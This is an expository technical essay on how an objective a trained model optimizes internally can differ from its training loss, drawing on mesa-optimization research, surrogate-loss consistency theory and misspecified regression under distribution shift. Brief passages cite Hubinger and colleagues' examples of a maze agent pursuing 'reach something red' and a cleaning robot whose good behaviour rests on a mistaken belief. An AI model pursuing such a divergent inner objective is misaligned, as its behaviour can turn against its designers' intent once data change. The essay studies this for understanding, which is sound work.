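# When a Learned Inner Objective Matches the Training Loss and When It Diverges

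## The training loss and the objective a model builds for itself

An inner objective is a quantity that a trained model optimizes while it processes an input. It can differ from the outer loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. A model can reach a low outer loss by minimizing a different quantity that happens to correlate with it on the training data. How much this matters depends on how close the two minima are, how well the model minimizes its inner objective, and what data people later give it. Statisticians have studied closely related problems for decades because they also often minimize one quantity in order to reduce another.

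### Training, and learning without training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Its designers choose a loss, a formula that turns the model's errors on a body of data into a single number, and an algorithm then changes the weights so as to make that number small. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. It computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

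$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Training repeats this update many times, usually on a small random batch of data each time. The weights stay fixed after training ends.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over positions and sequences. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a small version of this. For each training sequence, the experimenters draw a table of transition probabilities at random from a fixed set and use it to generate the tokens. The weights change after every batch of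 128 sequences. The model's input doesn't include the table, so to predict well the model has to infer from the tokens so far which table produced them.

In-context learning means improving at a task in this way, from the input and with no change to the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented the language model GPT-3. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* quotes their definition of it as the "inner loop" of a longer process, running within the forward pass (one run of the input through the network). In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) give a typical prompt, which pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then leaves "goodbye" for the model to complete. They want the term to cover much more, including any sequence task in which earlier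 material non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions. Their minimal case is a memory task in which the network receives a vector and must output it again after a delay. A network trained on this task can reproduce vectors that never occurred in training. That hardly counts as learning, but the intermediate values the network computes for this one input must depend on the new vector.

### Two objectives

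If a fixed network can learn from its input, it may do so by optimizing something. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave this possibility its vocabulary. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; the search took place in the designer's head. Gradient descent is the "base optimizer", and its criterion is the "base objective". When it finds a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a "mesa-optimizer" and its criterion the "mesa-objective". Outer loss and inner objective are plainer names for the two criteria. (The base objective may also be a reward, in which case the outer loss is its negative.)

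Why would training produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the environment has $N$ kinds of instance, each needing a completely different policy, and that training has a total effort $P$ to spend. It can spend part of it, $f(x)$, on building a network that applies effort $x$ of its own to whichever instance it meets. The remainder goes on tuning ready-made responses and has to spread over all $N$ instances. Each instance then receives

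$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x)=N$. More inner optimization is worthwhile until the optimization power needed to add another unit reaches $N$, so if that requirement rises with $x$, a more varied environment favours more inner optimization. The authors acknowledge that the assumptions are questionable. Still, the model fits sequence prediction rather well, because each sequence can follow its own rule and no store of ready-made answers would cover them all.

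Nothing in this argument fixes what the inner objective will be. Assuming that the network finds the best policy for its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues write the relation as

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy of the network with weights $\theta$. The inner objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ enters the first expression only through the policy. Two inner objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training data therefore get the same score. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red: "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards until someone paints a door blue.

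For prediction, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, write both objectives out. Their transformers (the type of network behind most language models) read a sequence of vectors $s_1,s_2,\dots,s_T$ and predict each next one. The outer loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big\|s_{t+1}-f_t(s_{1:t},\theta)\big\|^2\Big],$$

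with $f_t$ the network's prediction from the first $t$ vectors and the average $\mathbb{E}$ running over all the sequences that training might draw. Their hypothesis, for which they find evidence in small transformers on synthetic data, is that the network fits a temporary linear model with parameters $\Phi$ to the sequence in front of it. The inner objective is

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\big\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\big\|^2,$$

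and the prediction is $\Phi_t s_t$, where $\Phi_t$ is whatever value the network has reached by time $t$. The weights $\theta$ are the same for every sequence, while $\Phi$ starts afresh with each.

This notion of an inner optimizer is looser than that of Hubinger and colleagues, because it includes a layer that takes a gradient step on one built-in objective and could not be redirected to another. The difference does not matter for comparing losses. The vector to be predicted, $s_{t+1}$, appears in the outer loss but cannot appear in $L_t$, because the network has not seen it yet. So even when both objectives measure squared error, the inner one is a surrogate that the network minimizes in place of the error in predicting $s_{t+1}$, much as classifiers minimize a smooth loss in place of their number of mistakes.

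### The solver gap and the objective gap

Write $R(f)$ for the outer loss of any rule $f$ that predicts from the context alone. Three such rules matter. Let $\hat f$ be the network's actual prediction, $f^{\text{in}}$ the prediction it would make with the exact minimizer of $L_t$, and $f^{\text{best}}$ the rule with the lowest outer loss. For squared error the best rule predicts the average of $s_{t+1}$ over all sequences that begin with the given context. Subtracting and adding $R(f^{\text{in}})$ gives

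$$R(\hat f)-R(f^{\text{best}})=\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f^{\text{in}})}_{\text{solver gap}}+\underbrace{R(f^{\text{in}})-R(f^{\text{best}})}_{\text{objective gap}}.$$

The identity holds for every network and loss, provided the inner objective has a minimizer. If it has several, as in least squares with fewer context examples than parameters, we have to choose one, such as the one with the smallest norm.

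The objective gap cannot be negative, because no rule beats the best one. The solver gap can be negative, but the two gaps must sum to at least zero, so an imperfect solver can offset at most the objective gap. If the inner objective is exactly right, that gap is zero, and an imperfect solver cannot improve the loss.

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet) makes a similar split for ordinary training, dividing a learner's excess error into approximation error (the model class is too narrow), estimation error (the data are finite) and optimization error (the algorithm stops before the minimum). Optimization error corresponds to the solver gap. The other two correspond roughly to the objective gap, but the benchmark differs. Bottou and Bousquet compare the learner with a predictor that has access to the true distribution, whereas $f^{\text{best}}$ has only the context,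 so the objective gap excludes errors that no predictor could avoid given only the context.

A small example has both gaps in it. Each task is a line through the origin, $y=wx+\text{noise}$, with the slope $w$ drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The context holds four examples with inputs of $+1$ or $-1$ and noise of variance 4. The inner objective is $\tfrac12\sum_i(y_i-\phi x_i)^2$, and its minimizer, the least-squares slope $\hat w$, equals the true slope plus an error of variance 1. Let the model start from $\phi=0$, take one gradient step and predict with the result. Its only weight is the step size $\theta$. One step brings it to $\phi=4\theta\hat w$, and its average squared error on a new input of $\pm1$, leaving out the noise in the new answer, is

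$$(1-4\theta)^2+(4\theta)^2.$$

Training minimizes this outer loss at $\theta=1/8$, where the model goes exactly halfway to the least-squares slope and the error is 0.5. The next case uses the same step size but more steps.

| Inner steps | Inner objective above its minimum | Outer loss above the best possible | Solver gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
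| 3 | 0.063 | 0.281 | −0.219 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The objective gap is 0.5 throughout. Plain least squares doesn't account for slopes near zero being more common than steep ones, so its exact minimizer overfits the noise. Taking only one step corrects this error completely, and every further step improves the inner objective but worsens the outer loss. In the end the model does no better than if it had ignored the examples.

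This is early stopping, and it is an old trick. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) traces it back to 1989 for neural networks and to 1974 in applied mathematics. The general mechanism appears in a formula by Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*. With a constant step size $\eta$ and least squares averaged over the examples, the error in the fitted parameters after $k$ steps is, along each principal direction $j$ of the inputs,

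$$(1-\eta\lambda_j)^k\,a_j+\big[1-(1-\eta\lambda_j)^k\big]\,b_j.$$

Here $\lambda_j$ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction, $a_j$ is the error at the start, and $b_j$ is the error that noise causes in the exact solution. When the steps are small, the first part shrinks and the second grows, so it is often best to stop partway.

We can also repair the objective instead of the solver. Adding a penalty of $2\phi^2$ to the example's inner objective moves its exact minimizer to $\hat w/2$, the best answer. This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters. The objective gap is then zero and stopping early gains nothing, consistent with a result of Sonthalia and colleagues that early stopping no longer helps once the ridge penalty is large enough. Early stopping and ridge regression generally perform similarly. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping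 for Least Squares* shows that, in the limit of tiny steps, the risk of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with a matching penalty. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show that when the true relationship is linear, suitably stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor, and on some problems it is far better than ridge regression even with the best-tuned penalty. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence about which objective a network minimizes, or how thoroughly.

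A trained system can also depend on its inner loss not being fully minimized. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied layers that update some of their weights on the input itself, and found that extra update steps lowered the inner loss but worsened performance on the task. Hubinger and colleagues call the same pattern in agents "suboptimality alignment". They imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. The robot cleans well because of this error, and stops once it has a better model of the world.

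### When the data change

A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generated the data, as when one fits a straight line to a curved relation. Fitting can then find at most the member of the class that best approximates a given data distribution. A prior, the distribution of tasks that a method assumes before it sees any examples, can also be misspecified. Plain least squares in the example has a misspecified prior because it behaves as if all slopes were equally likely when they are not.

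Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Sometimes the relation between input and output changes. In an example from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a language model trained before 2023 may still place the footballer Messi at Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and output stays the same. This is largely harmless for a well-specified model. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove for a broad range of such models that the ordinary fit to the training data is within a constant factor of the best that any method can do on the new inputs. The guarantee fails for misspecified models, because the best approximation for the old inputs can differ drastically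 from the best one for the new inputs.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out a limit of the definition. When new inputs fall outside the range of the training data, the data do not determine how output relates to input for those inputs, so the claim that this relation "stayed the same" is an assumption about the world.

If that assumption holds in the example and every input is doubled to $+2$ or $-2$, in both the context and the question, the lowest achievable error becomes 0.8. Ridge regression with its old penalty achieves this, and exact least squares comes close, at 1.0. The trained model still takes one step of size $1/8$, but the gradient is four times as steep, so the model ends up at twice the least-squares slope, with an error of 8. The objective gap falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while the solver gap goes from −0.5 to +7. The model and ridge regression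 made identical predictions on the training inputs, so no test on such inputs could have distinguished them.

Three questions therefore apply to every inner objective. Would its exact minimizer give the best prediction or action? Does the model reach that minimizer, and if not, does stopping short help or hurt? Do both answers still hold when the distribution changes?

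## Classification: replacing the count of errors with a smoother loss

Classification is the best understood case of minimizing one loss to reduce another. The target is the share of inputs that a classifier labels wrongly, but people usually train classifiers on the hinge, logistic or squared loss instead. If the classifier can be any function, a simple test determines whether minimizing the substitute loss also minimizes the error rate. The guarantee is much weaker if the classifier has to be, say, a straight line.

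### Why the error count is hard to minimize

Suppose each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts the sign of a score $f(x)$. The margin $\alpha=yf(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The target is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for $\alpha\le 0$ and 0 otherwise. Each surrogate replaces this loss with a smoother function $\varphi(\alpha)$. The squared loss $(y-f(x))^2$ has this form because it equals $(1-\alpha)^2$ when $y$ is $\pm1$.

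The 0–1 loss is a step function, so a tiny change in the weights normally changes no prediction. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to reduce the loss. Other search methods don't solve the problem either, because minimizing the error count on a sample is computationally intractable for many classes of functions, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. The usual surrogate losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never runs below it. If the score is also linear in the weights, the average loss is convex in the weights, and any local minimum is a global one.

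### Consistency and calibration

Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier and $R^*$ the lowest error rate that any function can reach. Let $R_\varphi(f)$ and $R_\varphi^*$ be the same quantities for the surrogate. The surrogate is consistent if, for every distribution of the data and every sequence of classifiers $f_1,f_2,\dots$,

$$R_\varphi(f_i)\to R_\varphi^*\quad\text{implies}\quad R(f_i)\to R^*.$$

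Calibration reduces this to a condition on a single input. Suppose the label at some input is $+1$ with probability $\eta$. A score $s$ then has expected surrogate loss

$$C_\eta(s)=\eta\,\varphi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-s).$$

The surrogate is calibrated if, for every $\eta\neq\tfrac12$, the infimum of $C_\eta$ over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly greater than its infimum over all scores. Bartlett and colleagues prove that calibration and consistency are equivalent when the classifier can be any function.

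A loss is calibrated in the sense used here if its best score has the same sign as the likelier label. The more familiar sense is about probabilities. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. The squared loss leads to usable probabilities, because its best score is $2\eta-1$, which can be solved for $\eta$. The hinge loss is calibrated only in the first sense, because its best score is $+1$ or $-1$ according to which label is likelier, and is the same for $\eta=0.51$ as for $\eta=0.99$.

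For convex surrogates there is a test that takes one line. A convex $\varphi$ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and $\varphi'(0)<0$. To see why this suffices, differentiate the expected loss at a score of zero:

$$C_\eta'(0)=(2\eta-1)\,\varphi'(0).$$

If $+1$ is the more likely label, this slope is negative, so a slightly positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. By convexity, every negative score has a higher expected loss than zero.

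This fails when the loss has a kink at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2\alpha}$ for $\alpha\le0$ and $e^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha>0$. It is convex and always decreasing, but its slope jumps from $-2$ to $-1$ at zero. For any $\eta$ between $1/3$ and $2/3$, the best score is zero, so inputs with $\eta=0.4$ and $\eta=0.6$ get the same score even though they need opposite labels.

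Convexity itself matters for the computation, not for calibration. The sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(k\alpha)$ is not convex and is still calibrated.

### How many errors a small surrogate excess allows

Training never reaches the minimum exactly, so we also need to know what an approximate minimizer guarantees. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\;\le\;R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*,$$

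where, for a convex calibrated loss, $\psi(t)=\varphi(0)-\min_s C_{(1+t)/2}(s)$ (strictly, the greatest lower bound, since some losses have no minimizer). The argument goes input by input. Choosing the less likely label adds $|2\eta-1|$ to the error rate at that input, and it adds at least $\psi(|2\eta-1|)$ to the surrogate loss. Because $\psi$ is convex, the inequality survives averaging over inputs.

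The table applies the bound to a surrogate excess of 0.02. All four losses equal 1 at a margin of zero, which puts them on a comparable scale.

| Surrogate | $\varphi(\alpha)$ | $\psi(t)$ | Largest excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-\alpha)$ | $t$ | 0.02 |
| Squared | $(1-\alpha)^2$ | $t^2$ | 0.14 |
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $\tfrac{1+t}{2}\log_2(1+t)+\tfrac{1-t}{2}\log_2(1-t)$ | 0.17 |
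| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-t^2}$ | 0.20 |

These worst cases can occur. Suppose every input has label $+1$ with probability 0.57. Under the squared loss, the best score is 0.14, with an expected loss of 0.98. A score just below zero raises the expected loss by only 0.02, to about 1, but it gives the label $-1$, which is wrong 57% of the time instead of 43%. Under the hinge loss, the same mistake raises the expected loss by about 0.14, as much as it raises the error rate.

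The damage is therefore greatest where the two labels are almost equally likely. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) gives a tighter bound for when the likelier label always has a probability of at least $\tfrac12+\beta$. For a squared loss set to zero beyond a margin of 1, which has the same $\psi$, the excess error is then at most the surrogate excess divided by $2\beta$, provided the surrogate excess is no more than $(2\beta)^2$. With $\beta=0.25$ and a surrogate excess of 0.02, the excess error is at most 0.04, compared with 0.14 without the assumption about the labels.

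Zhong shows that, without such an assumption, the square root appears under mild conditions for smooth margin losses in general. The exception is a smooth loss that is linear around zero. If $\varphi(\alpha)=1-\alpha$ for margins between $-c$ and $c$, a score of size $c$ with the right sign lowers the expected loss by $c\,|2\eta-1|$ relative to a score of zero, so $\psi(t)\ge ct$. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) develops smooth losses with linear rates for classification and structured outputs.

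### Three labels and no majority

The hinge loss loses its guarantee in a popular extension to several labels. Crammer and Singer's version gives each label $k$ a score $s_k$, predicts the label with the highest score, and charges

$$\max\Big(0,\;1+\max_{k\neq y}s_k-s_y\Big).$$

Let three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Give the likeliest a lead of $g$ over the other two, with $g$ between 0 and 1. The loss is $1-g$ when that label occurs and $1+g$ when either of the others does, so the expected loss is

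$$0.4(1-g)+0.6(1+g)=1+0.2g.$$

Any lead raises the expected loss, and a lead for one of the less likely labels raises it more, so the minimum is a three-way tie. The prediction then depends on how the program breaks ties, and it may pick a label that is wrong 70% of the time when the best label is wrong only 60% of the time. If the likeliest label had probability 0.6, giving it a lead of $g$ would lower the expected loss to $1-0.2g$, and the method would find that label. With only two labels, one always has a majority except in an exact tie, so the two-label hinge loss avoids this problem.

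Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, note that early work on multiclass problems found one hinge-type surrogate that was calibrated and several other widely used ones that were not. Zhong adds that, in general, no useful bound of the kind above exists for the Crammer–Singer loss with the hinge. Yet Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, observe that this loss often works well in practice. Both findings can hold because the calculation above fails only where no label has a majority.

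### Surrogates that are partly consistent

A yes-or-no verdict on consistency can be too coarse. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2017) replaces it with a calibration function $H(\varepsilon)$, the smallest excess surrogate loss possible when the excess target loss is at least $\varepsilon$. A consistent surrogate has $H(\varepsilon)>0$ for every positive $\varepsilon$. If $H(\varepsilon)$ is positive only for $\varepsilon$ above some level, training can still reduce the excess target loss to that level.

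One of their examples groups labels into blocks. The target weights getting the exact label wrong by 0.4 and getting the block wrong by 0.6. A model that scores only blocks cannot tell the labels within a block apart, and minimizing its surrogate may leave the target 0.2 above the lowest value achievable with such scores. But above that level, $H$ grows exponentially faster than for a consistent surrogate. When $H$ is convex, the number of training steps in the guarantee is proportional to $1/H(\varepsilon)^2$, so a consistent surrogate with a tiny $H$ can be useless in practice. $H$ can easily be that small when the labels are whole sequences, whose number grows exponentially with their length.

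Using fewer scores has a similar drawback. A consistent convex surrogate for picking the most likely of $n$ labels needs at least $n-1$ scores. *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode* (Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues, 2024) studies surrogates with fewer. Suppose four labels sit at the corners of a square, and a model is trained to output a point in the plane, with the squared distance to the correct corner as its loss. The best output is the average of the corners, weighted by their probabilities. If two opposite corners have probability ½ each, the best output is the centre of the square, and the same is true of the other two corners. Whatever label the program assigns to the centre, that label has probability zero in one of these cases. Nueve and colleagues call this a hallucination and prove that surrogates built this way with fewer than $n-1$ scores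 always produce one for some label probabilities.

The guarantee is restored if, at every input, some label has a probability above ½. That label then outweighs all the others together in each coordinate, so the nearest corner is the right one. This works for $2^d$ labels on the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, for any $d$. For a more compressed code, which represents rankings of $d$ items by $d$ numbers, the guarantee requires the most likely ranking to have a probability above $1-1/d$, which is 0.9 for ten items.

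### When only the exact minimizer is right

A surrogate can also have the right minimizer and still be unsafe to minimize approximately. Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, construct such a case from a classifier that may abstain. A wrong label costs 1, abstaining costs ¼ and a right label costs nothing, so abstaining is best whenever the likelier label has a probability below ¾. The surrogate is

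$$(1-uy)^2+|u|,$$

and the classifier abstains at $u=0$ and otherwise predicts the sign of $u$. The expected surrogate loss is lowest at exactly $u=0$ whenever abstaining is best, so exact minimization always gives an optimal decision. Now let both labels have probability ½ and let the solver stop at $u=0.001$. The surrogate is only about 0.001 above its minimum, but the classifier guesses instead of abstaining, and the expected cost doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. No other rule for turning $u$ into a decision repairs this.

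Khurana and colleagues show that for convex surrogates of a single score that are differentiable, and so have no kink at zero, having the right exact minimizers is enough for calibration. (They assume that for each label the scores with the lowest loss form a nonempty, closed and bounded set, which excludes some common losses such as the squared hinge.) With two or more scores, this is no longer enough, even for very well-behaved losses. Their stronger condition requires all label distributions that share an optimal score vector to have the same set of best decisions. This condition implies calibration under the same assumption, and the two are equivalent for strongly convex differentiable losses, which curve upward at least as fast as some parabola. The condition is practical because one can check it from the minimizers alone, without examining everything near them.

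### A classifier that has to be a straight line

So far we have assumed that the classifier's score can be set separately for each input. In a real model class the scores depend on one another, and then even the exact minimizer of a calibrated loss can make avoidable errors.

Take three points at $x=0$ with label $-1$, one at $x=1$ with label $+1$, and one at $x=10$ with label $+1$. A threshold at 0.5 classifies all five correctly, and so does the sign of the line $2x-1$. The least-squares line, however, is

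$$f(x)=0.172x-0.578.$$

The least-squares line changes sign near $x=3.36$ and misclassifies the point at $x=1$, for an error rate of 20%. It has the lowest average squared loss of any line, 0.506, while every line that classifies all five points correctly has a loss of at least 0.657. The squared loss also penalizes scores that have the correct sign but are too large in magnitude. For example, the line $2x-1$ has a score of 19 at $x=10$, which gives the correct label but a squared loss of 324. A curve could pass through all five labels, which would minimize both the squared loss and the error rate.

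The hinge loss doesn't penalize large correct scores and works on these five points, but it fails on others. Consider lines through the origin, $f(x)=wx$, with nine points at $x=1$ labelled $+1$ and one at $x=10$ labelled $-1$. Any positive $w$ misclassifies only one of the ten points. But the total hinge loss is 10 at $w=0$, rises for positive $w$, and reaches its minimum of 9.9 at $w=-0.1$, which misclassifies nine of them.

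These examples do not contradict the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which compares a classifier with the best of all functions. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) points out that consistency in that sense gives no information about a restricted class. The natural replacement is $H$-consistency, where $H$ now stands for the class. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) define it to mean that whenever the surrogate loss of classifiers in $H$ approaches the lowest in $H$, their error rate also approaches the lowest in $H$.

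Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong turned this into numerical bounds, which Zhong's thesis collects. For a classifier $h$ in the class, they have the form

$$\psi_H\big(R(h)-R^*_H+M\big)\;\le\;R_\varphi(h)-R^*_{\varphi,H}+M_\varphi,$$

where $R^*_H$ and $R^*_{\varphi,H}$ are the lowest error rate and surrogate loss within the class, and $\psi_H$ depends on the class as well as the loss. The new terms $M$ and $M_\varphi$ are "minimizability gaps", one for each loss. A minimizability gap is the loss of the best single member of the class, minus the loss we would get if we could pick a different member for each input.

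In the five-point example, a line can pass through any single point, so choosing a separate line for each point would bring the squared loss to zero, and the gap is $M_\varphi=0.506$. The gap for the error count is zero because one threshold classifies every point correctly. With $\psi_H(t)=t^2$, the excess error of the exact least-squares line could be as high as $\sqrt{0.506}=0.71$ under the bound, but it is actually 0.2. The bound is correct but too loose here to guarantee a small error.

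The $H$-consistency bound is tighter than the bound of Bartlett and colleagues when the class limits the size of the scores. Suppose the labels have no noise, all scores in the class lie between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, and one member gives every input a score of size 0.8 with the right sign. This classifier makes no errors, but its hinge loss is 0.2, while an unrestricted function could reach zero. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues therefore guarantees only that its error rate is at most 0.2. The minimizability gap of the hinge loss is zero, since no other member has a lower loss at any input, and the $H$-consistency bound correctly gives zero excess error. In general, according to *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023), a surrogate's minimizability gap never exceeds the loss added by restricting the class and can be strictly smaller.

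Training cannot remove the gap, which Zhong describes as a property of the class and the data distribution that we cannot hope to estimate or minimize. *A Universal Growth Rate* shows that, under general assumptions, any bound of this type must contain such terms. The ranking of losses can also change with the class. Zhong cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that are consistent for the restricted class but not for all functions did significantly better than one that is consistent for all functions.

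Awasthi, Frank and colleagues study a stricter target, which counts an input as an error if any change to it, up to a small fixed size, would lead to a wrong label. They prove that no continuous surrogate is consistent for this target without assumptions about the data, even though some satisfy the corresponding input-by-input condition. They also prove consistency for a non-convex loss and classes such as linear classifiers when, among other conditions, the class contains a function that reaches the surrogate's minimum.

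### What carries over to an inner objective

When a model fits something to its own input, the restricted class is whatever the inner fit can express, which may be far narrower than what the whole network can compute. The transformers of von Oswald and colleagues appear to fit only a linear model. A network like this might receive the five labelled points as context, fit a line by least squares and predict the sign. If the queries come from the same five points, its error rate is 20%, although 0% was possible. This error is all objective gap, so a more exact inner solver would not reduce it, but richer features for the inner fit would, even with the same inner loss.

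The size of the problem also depends on where the inputs lie. The point at $x=10$ would do no harm if it lay closer than about 2.7. Training a network only on such compact contexts would not favor a different inner loss or a richer inner fit.

The classification theorems do not apply directly in this setting, for two reasons. First, they concern losses averaged over the whole data distribution, but an inner fit has only the examples in its context, which adds small-sample error. Second, they assume a condition on the loss's slope at zero. A statistician can check this condition before using the hinge loss, but an inner objective that emerges from training comes with no such check.

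## Regression: fitting a straight line to a curve, then changing the inputs

A straight line can follow a gentle curve closely over a short range of inputs and miss it badly outside that range. More data from the same range won't fix this, because no line matches the curve. Statisticians have worked out what a fit converges to when no model in its class is correct, how that limit depends on the distribution of inputs, and when reweighting the data corrects the fit.

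### What a misspecified fit converges to

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter $\theta$ that makes the observed data most probable. Suppose the data have density $g$ and the model class offers densities $f_\theta$. The method then maximizes the average of $\log f_\theta(Y_i)$ over the sample. As the sample grows, this average approaches its expected value, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta(Y)]=\mathbb{E}_g[\log g(Y)]-D(g\,\|\,f_\theta),\qquad D(g\,\|\,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\log\frac{g(Y)}{f(Y)}\right].$$

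$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Only the second part depends on $\theta$, so in the limit maximizing the likelihood means minimizing the divergence. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives this argument along with a short proof that $D$ is never negative. Because $-\log$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

$$D(g\,\|\,f)\;\ge\;-\log \mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\frac{f(Y)}{g(Y)}\right]=-\log 1=0,$$

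with equality only if $f=g$. If the class contains $g$, the estimate therefore converges to the truth. If it doesn't, the estimate converges to the nearest member of the class, provided there is a single nearest one. This is the best approximation.

The sketch omits the conditions under which the maximizer converges along with the average. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) covers them. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014), by Buja, Berk and colleagues, traces the theory back through Peter Huber's work of 1967 to David Cox in 1961. White's estimator has a well-defined limit, which may not be the quantity the investigator wanted. Shalizi notes in a review of White's later book that some forms of misspecification prevent even convergence to the best approximation.

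In regression the model gives a density for the output $y$ at each input $x$, and the relevant divergence is an average over inputs:

$$\int p(x)\,D\big(g(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\,dx,$$

where $p$ is the density of the inputs. If the truth and the model both have normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence at $x$ is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. The nearest line is then the least-squares line. But it is nearest only for inputs distributed as $p$, so changing $p$ can change the line.

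### One parabola, two best lines

Let the truth be $y=x^2$ without noise, and let the model class be all straight lines. For inputs uniform over $[0,1]$, the best slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both are $1/12$, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the average point $(1/2,\,1/3)$, which makes it

$$y=x-\tfrac16,\qquad\text{with mean squared error } \tfrac1{180}.$$

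For inputs uniform over $[1,2]$, the same calculation gives

$$y=3x-\tfrac{13}{6},\qquad\text{again with mean squared error } \tfrac1{180}.$$

Now use the first line on $[1,2]$. It differs from the second by $2(x-1)$, and the average of $4(x-1)^2$ over the interval is $4/3$. The errors of the best line are uncorrelated with any linear function of $x$, so the two parts add up:

$$\tfrac1{180}+\tfrac43=\tfrac{241}{180}\approx1.34.$$

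This is 241 times the error of the best line, which is $1/180$. No straight line could have a smaller error, but the best line would have avoided the rest.

The first line's error grows quickly with the size of the shift. If the test inputs are uniform over $[d,1+d]$, its error is $1+60d^2+180d^4$ times that of the best line. A shift of 0.1 raises the error by about 60%, a shift of 0.5 raises it 27-fold, and a shift of 2 raises it more than 3,000-fold.

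Buja and colleagues prove that, when the relation of output to input is held fixed, the best least-squares line depends on the input distribution if and only if the true mean of the output is a nonlinear function of the input. Two studies of different populations can therefore fit the same model to the same variables and get different slopes, each correct for its own population. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the idea to other kinds of regression and proposes defining misspecification as this dependence on the input distribution. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) stresses that more data improves the estimate of the best approximation but does not eliminate the approximation's error.

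Nonlinearity also makes the fit depend on which inputs are in the sample, even without noise. A line through two points of the parabola has slope $x_1+x_2$, so the points at 0 and 0.5 give a slope of 0.5, and the points at 0.5 and 1 give a slope of 1.5. The usual formulas for standard errors don't account for this variation. In Buja and colleagues' data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the coefficient for the share of industrial buildings was 2.8 standard errors from zero under the usual formula, but about 1.5 under a formula that allows for nonlinearity and uneven noise.

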